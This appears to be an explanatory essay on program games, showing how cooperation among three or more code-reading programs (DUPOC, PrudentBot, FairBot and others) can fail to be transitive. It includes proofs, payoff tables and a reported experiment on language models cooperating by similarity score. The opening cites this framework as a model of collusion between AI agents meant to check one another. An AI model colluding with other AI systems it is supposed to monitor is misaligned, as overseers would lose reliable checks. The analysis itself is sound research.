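# Non-transitive cooperation among three or more different conditional programs

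## Programs that read each other's code, and what it means for cooperation to be non-transitive

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the source code of the others, and the programs' outputs count as the players' moves. A player can therefore make a conditional commitment that the other side can check, such as "my program cooperates with yours if yours cooperates with mine". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, list AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions among the things the model could describe. Cooperation between the programs need not be good for anyone else. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use such cooperation to model collusion between AI agents whose job is to check one another.

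Much of the work on program games is about whether two players' programs will cooperate. With a third program, cooperation can be non-transitive, meaning that programs A and B cooperate with each other, and so do B and C, but A and C defect against each other. This can happen when people write their programs separately, even if none of the programs has a bug and everyone acts in good faith.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with programs as players

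In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs here are the ones that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

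Each player now submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A(B) denotes the action that program A outputs after reading the source code of program B. If one player submits A and the other submits B, the outcome is the pair of actions A(B) and B(A), and the players receive the payoffs in the table. Both programs must halt for this outcome to be defined. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a programming language without loops to guarantee this. Alternatively, a program that never halts can be counted as defecting.

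A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions, so no player can get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. Tennenholtz coined the name, but Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already shown that programs with access to each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ariel Rubinstein discussed such games in a 1998 book.

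Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can reach any combination of payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves if all the others tried to minimize it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. Many different programs support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, so two players who each choose one of them may still end up with programs that do not cooperate with each other.

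### How one program can test another

The two simplest programs ignore what they read:

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

A conditional program, by contrast, cooperates only if its opponent passes a check, here called its cooperation test. Most programs in the literature run this test by comparing text, searching for a proof, or simulating the opponent.

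Comparing text is the method of McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Their program, which also goes by the name CliqueBot, cooperates with exact copies of itself:

```
CopyChecker(opponent):
    if opponent's text = my own text:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But it is fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different copy-checker, the two versions will defect against each other, even though they embody the same idea. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

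A program that reasons about its opponent's behaviour can overlook differences in wording. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation", also known as the proof-based FairBot or DupocBot) looks for a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") has the two actions the other way round. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define both with a proof budget k, the greatest length of proof for which the program searches:

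```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of length at most k shows
       that opponent(DUPOC(k)) = C:
        return C
    else:
        return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if some proof of length at most k shows
       that opponent(CUPOD(k)) = D:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The proof search needs a budget because no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. If the program finds no proof within the budget, it takes its default action.

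As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it never receives the payoff of 0. Under the same condition, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, so it never receives the payoff of 4. CUPOD defects against its own copy when k is large, whereas two DUPOCs cooperate, even though these guarantees might suggest that CUPOD is the more cooperative program.

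### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

At first sight, two DUPOCs should not cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like a regress that no finite proof could contain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

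The guess is wrong because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Let S be a formal proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The theorem runs:

> If S proves "if P is provable in S, then P", then S proves P.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because S cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" for a given statement P only when S can prove P itself.

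Take two DUPOCs, D1 and D2, written by different people, and ignore the budget for a moment. Let P be the statement "D1 and D2 both cooperate with each other". Barasz and colleagues give essentially this argument, which they credit to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev:

1. Suppose that S contains a proof of P. Then S also contains a proof that D2 cooperates with D1, and a proof that D1 cooperates with D2.
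2. D1 finds the proof about D2 and cooperates. D2 finds the proof about D1 and cooperates. So P is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the code of the two programs, so S can carry them out itself. S therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The same argument does not show that both programs defect, because it fails at step 3. DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation and defects when it finds none. To get from "S proves that both defect" to "both defect", S would have to prove that it contains no proof of cooperation. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which S cannot do if it is consistent.

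When the budget is restored, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that DUPOC(k) still cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this for one fully specified proof system and checked the proof by computer. The two programs don't need to be copies. Barasz and colleagues observe that the argument also works for programs in different programming languages, and for many pairs that search in different proof systems.

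### Testing by simulation

The most direct test would be to run the opponent and see what it does. If both programs do this, though, each run starts another and neither ever halts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε:

```
GroundedFairBot(ε)(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
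        return opponent(GroundedFairBot(ε))
```

When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability ε, so it takes 1/ε runs on average (20 runs if ε is 0.05). The innermost run returns C and each run outside it copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

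An unconditional defector can sometimes exploit the outright cooperation. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no more than 3, the reward for cooperating, as long as ε is at most 2/3, which is the bound Oesterheld gives for equilibrium under these payoffs.

Oesterheld proved that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with DUPOC, although the first runs its opponent's code and the second searches for proofs. So quite different programs can cooperate, but two programs that both cooperate with a third do not necessarily cooperate with each other.

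### Cooperation as a relation between programs

Programs A and B cooperate with each other when A(B) = C and B(A) = C. This is a relation between programs, so we can ask which of the usual properties of relations it has.

Mutual cooperation is symmetric only because its definition requires both programs to cooperate. One-sided cooperation is not symmetric, since CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot but DefectBot defects. A program also need not cooperate with its own copy. DefectBot trivially does not, and, more surprisingly, neither does CUPOD.

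Cooperation is transitive if, whenever A and B cooperate with each other and B and C do too, A and C also cooperate. Some cooperation tests guarantee this. Copy-checkers cooperate only if their texts are identical, and having identical text is a transitive relation. The economist Nakayama generalised the copy-checker to a "kinship-recognizing program", which accepts similar programs as well as copies, where similarity is an equivalence relation. Equivalence relations are transitive by definition, so cooperation is transitive among programs that all use the same one. Most cooperation tests are not equivalence relations, and for them transitivity has to be proved case by case.

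The compatibility graph of a set of programs has a point for each program and a line between any two that cooperate with each other when paired. Three different programs A, B and C form a connected triple if lines join A to B and B to C. The triple is open if no line joins its ends, A and C. In the strict case, both ends defect and get 1 each. In the looser case, one end cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 4.

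It is enough to look for open triples, because a compatibility graph without them splits into separate groups in which every program cooperates with every other. If two programs are linked only through intermediaries, the first three programs on the shortest route between them form an open triple, since a line between the first and the third would make the route shorter.

### The simplest case: lists of partners

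The easiest way to build an open triple is to loosen the copy-checker. Barasz and colleagues mention the option of giving a program a list of acceptable source codes, so that it cooperates with any opponent on the list:

```
PartnerList(opponent):
    if opponent's text is on my list:
        return C
    else:
        return D

A's list:  A, B
B's list:  A, B, C
C's list:  B, C
```

(A program cannot literally contain the full text of another program that contains its own full text. But the three can rebuild one another's code from a common template, by the same trick that lets a program print its own source.)

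A and B are on each other's lists, so they cooperate. So do B and C. A does not accept C, C does not accept A, and both defect. This is a strict open triple. If every pair plays its own game, the payoffs come out as follows:

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 4 |

Each of the three programs is a sound choice on its own. It cooperates with its own copy, forms a cooperative program equilibrium with B, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Yet the three together are not in equilibrium, because the player who submitted A could have raised their total from 4 to 6 by submitting a second copy of B, which would have made all three pairs cooperate. This happened because the players chose their lists separately, and "is on the list of" is not a transitive relation.

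Barasz and colleagues call cooperation based on lists brittle, because the programmer has to decide in advance which programs to include and the program works nothing out for itself. That is a good objection to lists, but replacing them does not remove the problem, because any cooperation test sorts opponents into those it accepts and those it rejects. A program that reasons its way to an answer has in effect a very long list, and nothing so far guarantees that the lists of different programs will match.

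### Playing in pairs and playing as a group

The table of totals assumes pairwise play, in which each pair of programs plays its own two-player game. A can cooperate with B and defect against C because the two moves are in separate games. In an open triple, A and C therefore each lose only the 2 points they could have gained from each other, and B loses nothing.

In group play, all the programs take part in one game. Each reads the code of all the others and outputs a single action, which is how Cooper and colleagues define a program game for any number of players. A can therefore no longer treat B and C differently. The compatibility graph does not determine A's action, because the graph records only what each program does when it reads one opponent.

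The partner lists alone do not determine how the three programs play together. If each program cooperates only when *every* other program is on its list, A and C defect because neither accepts the other. B accepts both, so it cooperates and is exploited, although it did best in pairwise play. If each program instead cooperates when *at least one* other program is on its list, all three cooperate, even though A and C would defect against each other as a pair. But this more generous rule is easy to exploit. If DefectBot replaces C, A and B still cooperate, since each has the other on its list.

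Some programs that work in pairs do not work in groups. Cooper and colleagues note that with two opponents to simulate instead of one, each run of the ε-grounded FairBot starts 2 − 2ε further runs on average. This average is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply without end, and three programs that would cooperate in every pair may never produce an action.

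## Tests that use a threshold of probability or similarity

Some cooperation tests compare a quantity with a cutoff. A program might cooperate only with opponents that defect against DefectBot at least 95% of the time, or only with opponents whose code differs from its own in at most ten lines. Two programmers can each choose a sensible cutoff and still write programs that defect against each other.

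### Four designs that all cooperate

In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld examined four programs that reach cooperation in different ways. Two of them are DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot ("the FairBot" from here on). The third is CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which Critch and colleagues introduced. DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC makes do with a weaker statement, that the opponent cooperates *if* CIMCIC does:

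```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if some proof shows that
       "if CIMCIC(opponent) = C, then opponent(CIMCIC) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

This definition and the next leave out the proof budget. CIMCIC never receives a payoff of 0, because it cooperates only after proving that if it does, the opponent will too. Two CIMCICs cooperate for the same reason as two DUPOCs, and Critch and colleagues proved that CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

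The fourth program is PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues designed it to defect against unconditional cooperators, so besides a proof that the opponent cooperates it demands a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The FairBot can never pass that second check, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the check to a probability of at least θ:

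```
PrudentBot(θ)(opponent):
    if some proof shows that opponent(PrudentBot(θ)) = C
       and some proof shows that opponent(DefectBot) = D
           with probability at least θ:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Oesterheld proved that any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε.

The proofs that involve the FairBot are short. Take DUPOC against the FairBot:

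1. If there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. So if there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates, the FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem here. The statement it tries to prove follows directly from the FairBot's code, because the FairBot copies whatever CIMCIC does. Oesterheld explains the compatibility by saying that playing against the FairBot is much like playing against a copy of oneself.

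Oesterheld remarks that the result is reassuring because programmers who pick different methods can still cooperate. But it requires θ to be at most 1 − ε, and two programmers who choose these numbers independently may not meet that condition.

### When θ and ε do not fit together

Suppose one player submits a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and another submits a FairBot with ε = 0.1. The FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9. A sound proof system therefore cannot prove that this probability is at least 0.95, so PrudentBot defects. The FairBot copies this defection with probability 0.9.

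With the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma table, PrudentBot earns 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 and the FairBot earns 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Both programs still cooperate with DUPOC, which defects against DefectBot every time and so passes PrudentBot's check at any θ. The result is an open triple with DUPOC in the middle:

| Program | Against PrudentBot | Against DUPOC | Against the FairBot | Total |
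|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot (θ = 0.95) | – | 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| DUPOC | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| FairBot (ε = 0.1) | 0.9 | 3 | – | 3.9 |

Oesterheld's Proposition 10 covers whether PrudentBot and the FairBot cooperate when θ is above or below 1 − ε. Its statement and proof differ on the case θ = 1 − ε. The statement counts it as a failure to cooperate, while the proof, like the theorem about all four programs, counts it as a success. The proof is right, because at θ = 1 − ε the FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability exactly θ, and PrudentBot requires a probability of *at least* θ. So the two fail to cooperate only when θ > 1 − ε.

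Programmers could easily miss this clash if they tested variants of one bot only against each other. Any two PrudentBots cooperate whatever their values of θ, and any two FairBots cooperate whatever their values of ε (up to 2/3). The original PrudentBot (θ = 1) does not cooperate with any FairBot, however small its ε.

Either player can get the pair to cooperate by changing one parameter. If PrudentBot's θ drops to 0.9, all three programs cooperate and each earns 6. However, PrudentBot then checks less strictly how opponents treat DefectBot, accepting programs from which DefectBot earns up to 1.3 on average, compared with 1.15 at θ = 0.95. To accept every FairBot that can be part of an equilibrium, PrudentBot would need a θ of 1/3, and it would then accept programs from which DefectBot earns 3, as much as a cooperator gets. The other player could instead lower ε to 0.05, which would double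 the average length of a chain of simulations between two such FairBots from 10 runs to 20.

A probabilistic version of DUPOC, also from Critch and colleagues, is even more sensitive. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, then cooperates with probability q if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies with q = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But when a version with q = 0.9 plays one with q = 0.8, both defect every time. The q = 0.8 version never cooperates with probability above 0.8, so the q = 0.9 version finds no proof and defects. The q = 0.8 version then finds no proof either, so it also defects.

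The FairBot can establish mutual cooperation with each of these two. With ε = 0.1, it would cooperate with the stricter version with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and with the laxer one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Both probabilities exceed the cutoff, so the argument from Löb's theorem still applies. The FairBot is in the middle of this triple, whereas it was at one end of the last one.

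### Cooperating with similar programs

A program can also cooperate with opponents that resemble it. Suppose we have some measure of the distance between two programs, and each program cooperates with any opponent within distance d:

```
SimilarityBot(d)(opponent):
    if distance(my code, opponent's code) ≤ d:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If three such programs A, B and C lie in that order on a line, one unit apart, and d = 1, then A cooperates with B and B cooperates with C. A and C are at distance 2, so they defect against each other. This is a strict open triple with totals of 4, 6 and 4, even though all three programs use the same cutoff.

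This could happen in practice when programmers modify a published template, B. Suppose the distance between two programs is the number of lines that differ, and the cutoff for cooperation is ten lines. One programmer changes ten lines of the template to get A, and another changes ten different lines to get C. Both new programs cooperate with the template, but they differ from each other in twenty lines, so they defect against each other.

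At d = 0 the rule becomes the copy-checker, which never produces an open triple, but only because it defects against everything except exact copies of itself. As Oesterheld notes, it cooperates with none of the four programs above. If it plays each of them once, with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, it gets 1 from each of the three proof-based programs and 1.3 from the FairBot, for a total of 4.3. DUPOC gets 3 from each of its three partners and 1 from the copy-checker, for a total of 10.

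### When a similarity rule is transitive

For some distances the rule is transitive at every cutoff. They are the ultrametrics. *Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) defines an ultrametric as a distance for which any three points x, y and z satisfy

> distance(x, y) ≤ max{distance(x, z), distance(y, z)}.

So two points can never be further apart than the larger of their distances to a third point. An ordinary distance only has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which allows them to be as far apart as the sum of those two distances.

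If a distance is an ultrametric and A and C are both within d of B, then A and C are within d of each other, whatever d is. *Axiomatic Construction of Hierarchical Clustering in Asymmetric Networks* (2013) uses the same fact to show that each cutoff splits the points into separate groups. If a distance is not an ultrametric, there are points A, B and C such that A and C are further from each other than either is from B. These points form an open triple when d is set to the larger of the two distances to B.

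Ultrametrics arise naturally from family trees. Suppose that four programs descend from one original, and let the distance between two of them be the number of releases since their last common ancestor:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Q** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **R** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **S** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With d = 1, P and Q cooperate and the other two are on their own. With d = 2, R joins them, and with d = 3 all four cooperate. There is no open triple at any cutoff. (A shared ancestor does not guarantee good behaviour, though, since anyone can take a cooperative program and make the next release defect.)

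*Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) describes the ultrametric condition as very restrictive. The two longest sides of every triangle must be equal, which is not true of three points on a line. A weaker condition is enough if the cutoff d is fixed in advance. For example, programs at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line form two tight clusters. If d is at least 1 and less than 9, programs cooperate within their own cluster and defect against the other. At d = 9, the two inner programs cooperate with each other, but each still defects against the other's neighbour.

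Measures of similarity between real AI systems are not usually ultrametrics. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) mostly measures the similarity of two language models as the share of test questions to which they give the same answer. Suppose that A and B disagree on 15% of the questions, and that B and C disagree on a different 15%. A and C then disagree on 30%. Each of them agrees with B on 85% of the questions, but they agree with each other on only 70%, so any required agreement above 70% and up to 85% produces an open triple.

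### When the cutoffs differ too

Kundu and colleagues also tested how language models respond to such scores. They told each of nine models how similar its opponent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and had it play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma ten times at each level. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and progressively less as similarity rose further.

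So models that read the same score can act on it differently. In the earlier example of models that agree 70% of the time, if A cooperates at 60% or above and C only at 80% or above, A cooperates and gets 0 while C defects and gets 4, although both cooperate with B. Scores in this range are realistic. When Kundu and colleagues compared five models, nearly all the similarity scores fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models' answers differed so much that they defected against each other almost every time.

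A sensible cutoff depends on the payoffs, so no single cutoff is correct for everyone. Kundu and colleagues model a player who expects the opponent to match any change in the player's choice with probability b. With the payoffs used here, switching from cooperation to defection yields 4 − 3b on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if b is above 1/3. For the payoffs in their main experiment, the break-even point is 1/2. When they raised the rewards for cooperation, most of the models they retested began to cooperate at lower scores. The reasoning is also controversial because it treats a player's own choice as evidence about what the other will do. A player who rejects this reasoning defects even at 100%, and GPT 5.4 mini often rejected it.

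*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which the programs never see each other's code. Each program learns only how different the two are, and it cooperates if this difference is at most its cutoff. In the paper's simplest example, a program consists only of its cutoff, and the difference between two programs is the gap between their cutoffs. Programs with cutoffs 1 and 2 differ by 1, so both cooperate, and the same is true of programs with cutoffs 2 and 3. But programs with cutoffs 1 and 3 differ by 2, so the program with cutoff 3 cooperates and the one with cutoff 1 defects. In general, two programs with positive cutoffs both cooperate if the larger cutoff is at most twice the smaller, and this relation is not transitive.

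### Loosening the cutoff

Raising d to 2 makes every pair cooperate on the line of three programs. But if a fourth program is added to the end of the line, the first and last are 3 apart and defect against each other, although both cooperate with the two programs between them. A line of n programs needs d = n − 1, and at that value the test no longer excludes any of them.

A looser test also cooperates with some defectors. If the distance counts differing lines of code, changing `return C` in SimilarityBot to `return D` produces a program that always defects but differs from the original in only one line. With any cutoff of one line or more, the original cooperates with this program and gets 0. Two copies of SimilarityBot are therefore in equilibrium only when the cutoff d is 0, which makes them copy-checkers.

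Measuring differences in behaviour instead of text helps, but only up to a point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out how far it helps when each program sees the gap between the cutoffs plus random noise. If the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and both players choose a cutoff of 1, both programs always cooperate and neither player gains by switching. For instance, a player who lowers their cutoff to 0.9 cooperates only 80% of the time, which gains them 0.2 points on average. But they lose 0.3 points on average because the opponent now cooperates only 90% of the time.

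If both players choose a cutoff of 2, they again always cooperate, but one of them can gain by dropping to 1. The measured difference between the programs is then between 1 and 2. The program with cutoff 2 always cooperates at that difference, while the program with cutoff 1 practically never does, so the player who switched gets 4 and the other gets 0. The largest safe cutoff equals the largest possible noise. If players raise their cutoffs further to cooperate with more distant programs, their choices are no longer an equilibrium.

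A program could also cooperate gradually less as the difference grows. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained neural networks to do this in a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They first taught each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against random networks, and then trained the networks in pairs. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, on a scale where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5. Without the first step, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. A gradual response softens the failure of an open triple but doesn't remove it. If programs always cooperate at distance 0, half the time at distance 1 and never at distance 2, the two programs at the ends of the line still defect against each other, and neighbours now cooperate only half the time.

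Another repair leaves d unchanged and counts two programs as similar if a chain of short steps connects them. *Tangles and Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) uses this relation to group data points. The relation is an equivalence relation, so it rules out open triples. On the line, A and C would cooperate because B links them. But A needs information about B to detect the link, and a program that reads only its opponent's code doesn't have it. If B is removed, A and C go back to defecting. Anyone who wants a defector accepted can also submit a few programs that bridge the gap to it.

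## Programs that judge others by how they treat a third program

A program can also decide whether to cooperate by checking how its opponent treats a third program, which does not have to take part in the game. CooperateBot and DefectBot are each only one line long, so any program can include copies of them and work out what its opponent would do against them.

Such a check can distinguish between two opponents that both cooperate with the program running it. But if programmers disagree about how a third program deserves to be treated, their programs may defect against each other even though both cooperate with DUPOC.

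### Why PrudentBot checks a third program

DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 points, although it would get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot but still cooperate with DUPOC and with copies of itself.

They showed that a program cannot do all of this if it considers only how the opponent acts towards the program itself. Their proof covers programs that act solely on what Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove about the opponent's behaviour. Suppose PA proves that such a program, X, cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC then finds this proof and cooperates with X, and PA can prove that too. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X therefore has the same information about both opponents, so if it cooperates with DUPOC, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

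DUPOC defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates with it. PrudentBot's second check uses this difference by searching for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot's first check searches in PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. Its second check searches for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and uses PA+1, which is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so showing that DUPOC defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself.

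*Yet More Modal Combat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a program that doesn't use a third program to judge its opponent. It combines a weaker and a stronger proof system and refers only to the game being played. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with copies of itself, but cooperates with only some versions of DUPOC.

### PrudentBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot

TitForTatBot, as Duclaux and colleagues define it, does to its opponent what the opponent would do to CooperateBot:

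```
TitForTatBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CooperateBot)
```

Despite the name, it needs no history of earlier rounds. It simulates one game between its opponent and CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move.

Assume for now that proofs can be of any length, so that a search succeeds whenever a proof exists. (With a limited proof budget, it is an open question whether PrudentBot and DUPOC cooperate.)

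**PrudentBot and DUPOC** cooperate:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it therefore contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and DUPOC defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this, so DUPOC passes PrudentBot's second check.
2. Only the first check remains. PrudentBot now cooperates if PA proves that DUPOC does, and DUPOC cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does.
3. This is the same situation as with two DUPOCs, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. (PA can confirm step 1 for itself, because it only has to check a finished proof in PA+1.)

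**DUPOC and TitForTatBot** cooperate too, and here Löb's theorem is not needed:

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot.
2. TitForTatBot copies this move and cooperates with DUPOC.
3. PA can prove both of these steps. DUPOC therefore finds a proof that TitForTatBot cooperates, and it cooperates as well.

**PrudentBot and TitForTatBot** defect against each other:

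1. CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first check but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against it.
2. TitForTatBot copies this move and defects against PrudentBot.
3. PA proves only true statements, so it contains no proof that TitForTatBot cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects.

TitForTatBot would pass PrudentBot's second check, which requires it to defect against DefectBot. It does so because DefectBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against TitForTatBot only because TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot.

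The result is a strict open triple:

| Program | Against PrudentBot | Against DUPOC | Against TitForTatBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DUPOC | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| TitForTatBot | 1 | 3 | – | 4 |

CooperateBot does not appear in this table. PrudentBot loses 2 points because of what it would do to a program that nobody submitted.

### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

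Barasz and colleagues think it is acceptable to exploit CooperateBot. They suggest that people hesitate to do so because they picture it as a person, when many things that always "cooperate" are not people. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost never does. This has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since the host might then negotiate with it.

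This is convincing as long as the encounter with CooperateBot affects nothing else. But in a program game, every other program can read how PrudentBot would treat CooperateBot and respond to that. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar objection under the post where LaVictoire, one of PrudentBot's designers, announced the paper.

The commenter described a series of "pseudo tit-for-tat" programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move, so level 1 is TitForTatBot. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects in return. Level 2 copies that defection, and the same happens at every higher level.

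Another program could do better by accepting one loss. Suppose it defects against level 0 but cooperates with all the others. Level 1 defects against it, but level 2 sees it cooperate with level 1 and cooperates, and so do all higher levels. DUPOC does better still in this company, because it cooperates with level 0 and so never sets off the chain of defections:

| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
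|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Defects against level 0 only | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A commenter in the discussion replied that these programs punish PrudentBot for playing correctly against another program. The commenter was content to defect against all of them unless they turned out to be more common than CooperateBots, which occur naturally.

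Both sides agree that the answer depends on how common each kind of program is. But with the payoffs used here, the reply overstates how many tit-for-tat programs there must be for DUPOC to come out ahead. Compared with DUPOC, PrudentBot gains 1 point from each CooperateBot and loses 2 points from each tit-for-tat program, so DUPOC does better once there are more than half as many tit-for-tat programs as CooperateBots.

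A tournament on LessWrong gives a little evidence of what programs people write. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), three of the 21 entries were CooperateBots. There were also programs that tested how their opponents treat third parties. One ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Someone who had sketched a program but never entered it posted the draft afterwards. It contained a note, never resolved, about whether to exploit CooperateBots or cooperate with them in the hope that programs that reward this would cooperate in return.

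Cooperating with CooperateBot is not always safe, either. One entrant announced before the tournament that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but the program they submitted defected against those programs and cooperated with all others. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC would get 1 against this program and PrudentBot would get 4.

### What it costs to close the triple

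If the player who submitted PrudentBot switches to DUPOC, all three pairs cooperate and each program earns 6. However, DUPOC gets 3 points from each CooperateBot it meets, while PrudentBot gets 4.

A cleverer version of PrudentBot could not avoid this trade-off. TitForTatBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, so any program that scores 4 against CooperateBot scores at most 1 against TitForTatBot, however it recognises CooperateBot. The design in *Yet More Modal Combat* never tests a third program, but TitForTatBot would still defect against it.

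The player who submitted TitForTatBot could also get all three programs to cooperate with each other by switching to DUPOC, since PrudentBot and DUPOC cooperate. The group would then no longer punish anyone for exploiting CooperateBot. But two DUPOCs are in program equilibrium and two TitForTatBots are not, because a program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against TitForTatBot gets 4 from TitForTatBot, which gets 0.

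Critch and colleagues give another reason to favour DUPOC. It cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, which gives programmers a reason to write code that others can easily check. No program's cooperation is easier to verify than CooperateBot's, and CooperateBot gets 3 points against DUPOC. It gets 0 against PrudentBot, which also requires its partners to defect against DefectBot. Whether that is a flaw in PrudentBot depends on whether one wants only to encourage code that is easy to verify or also to discourage blind cooperation.

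### OBot, which demands the opposite

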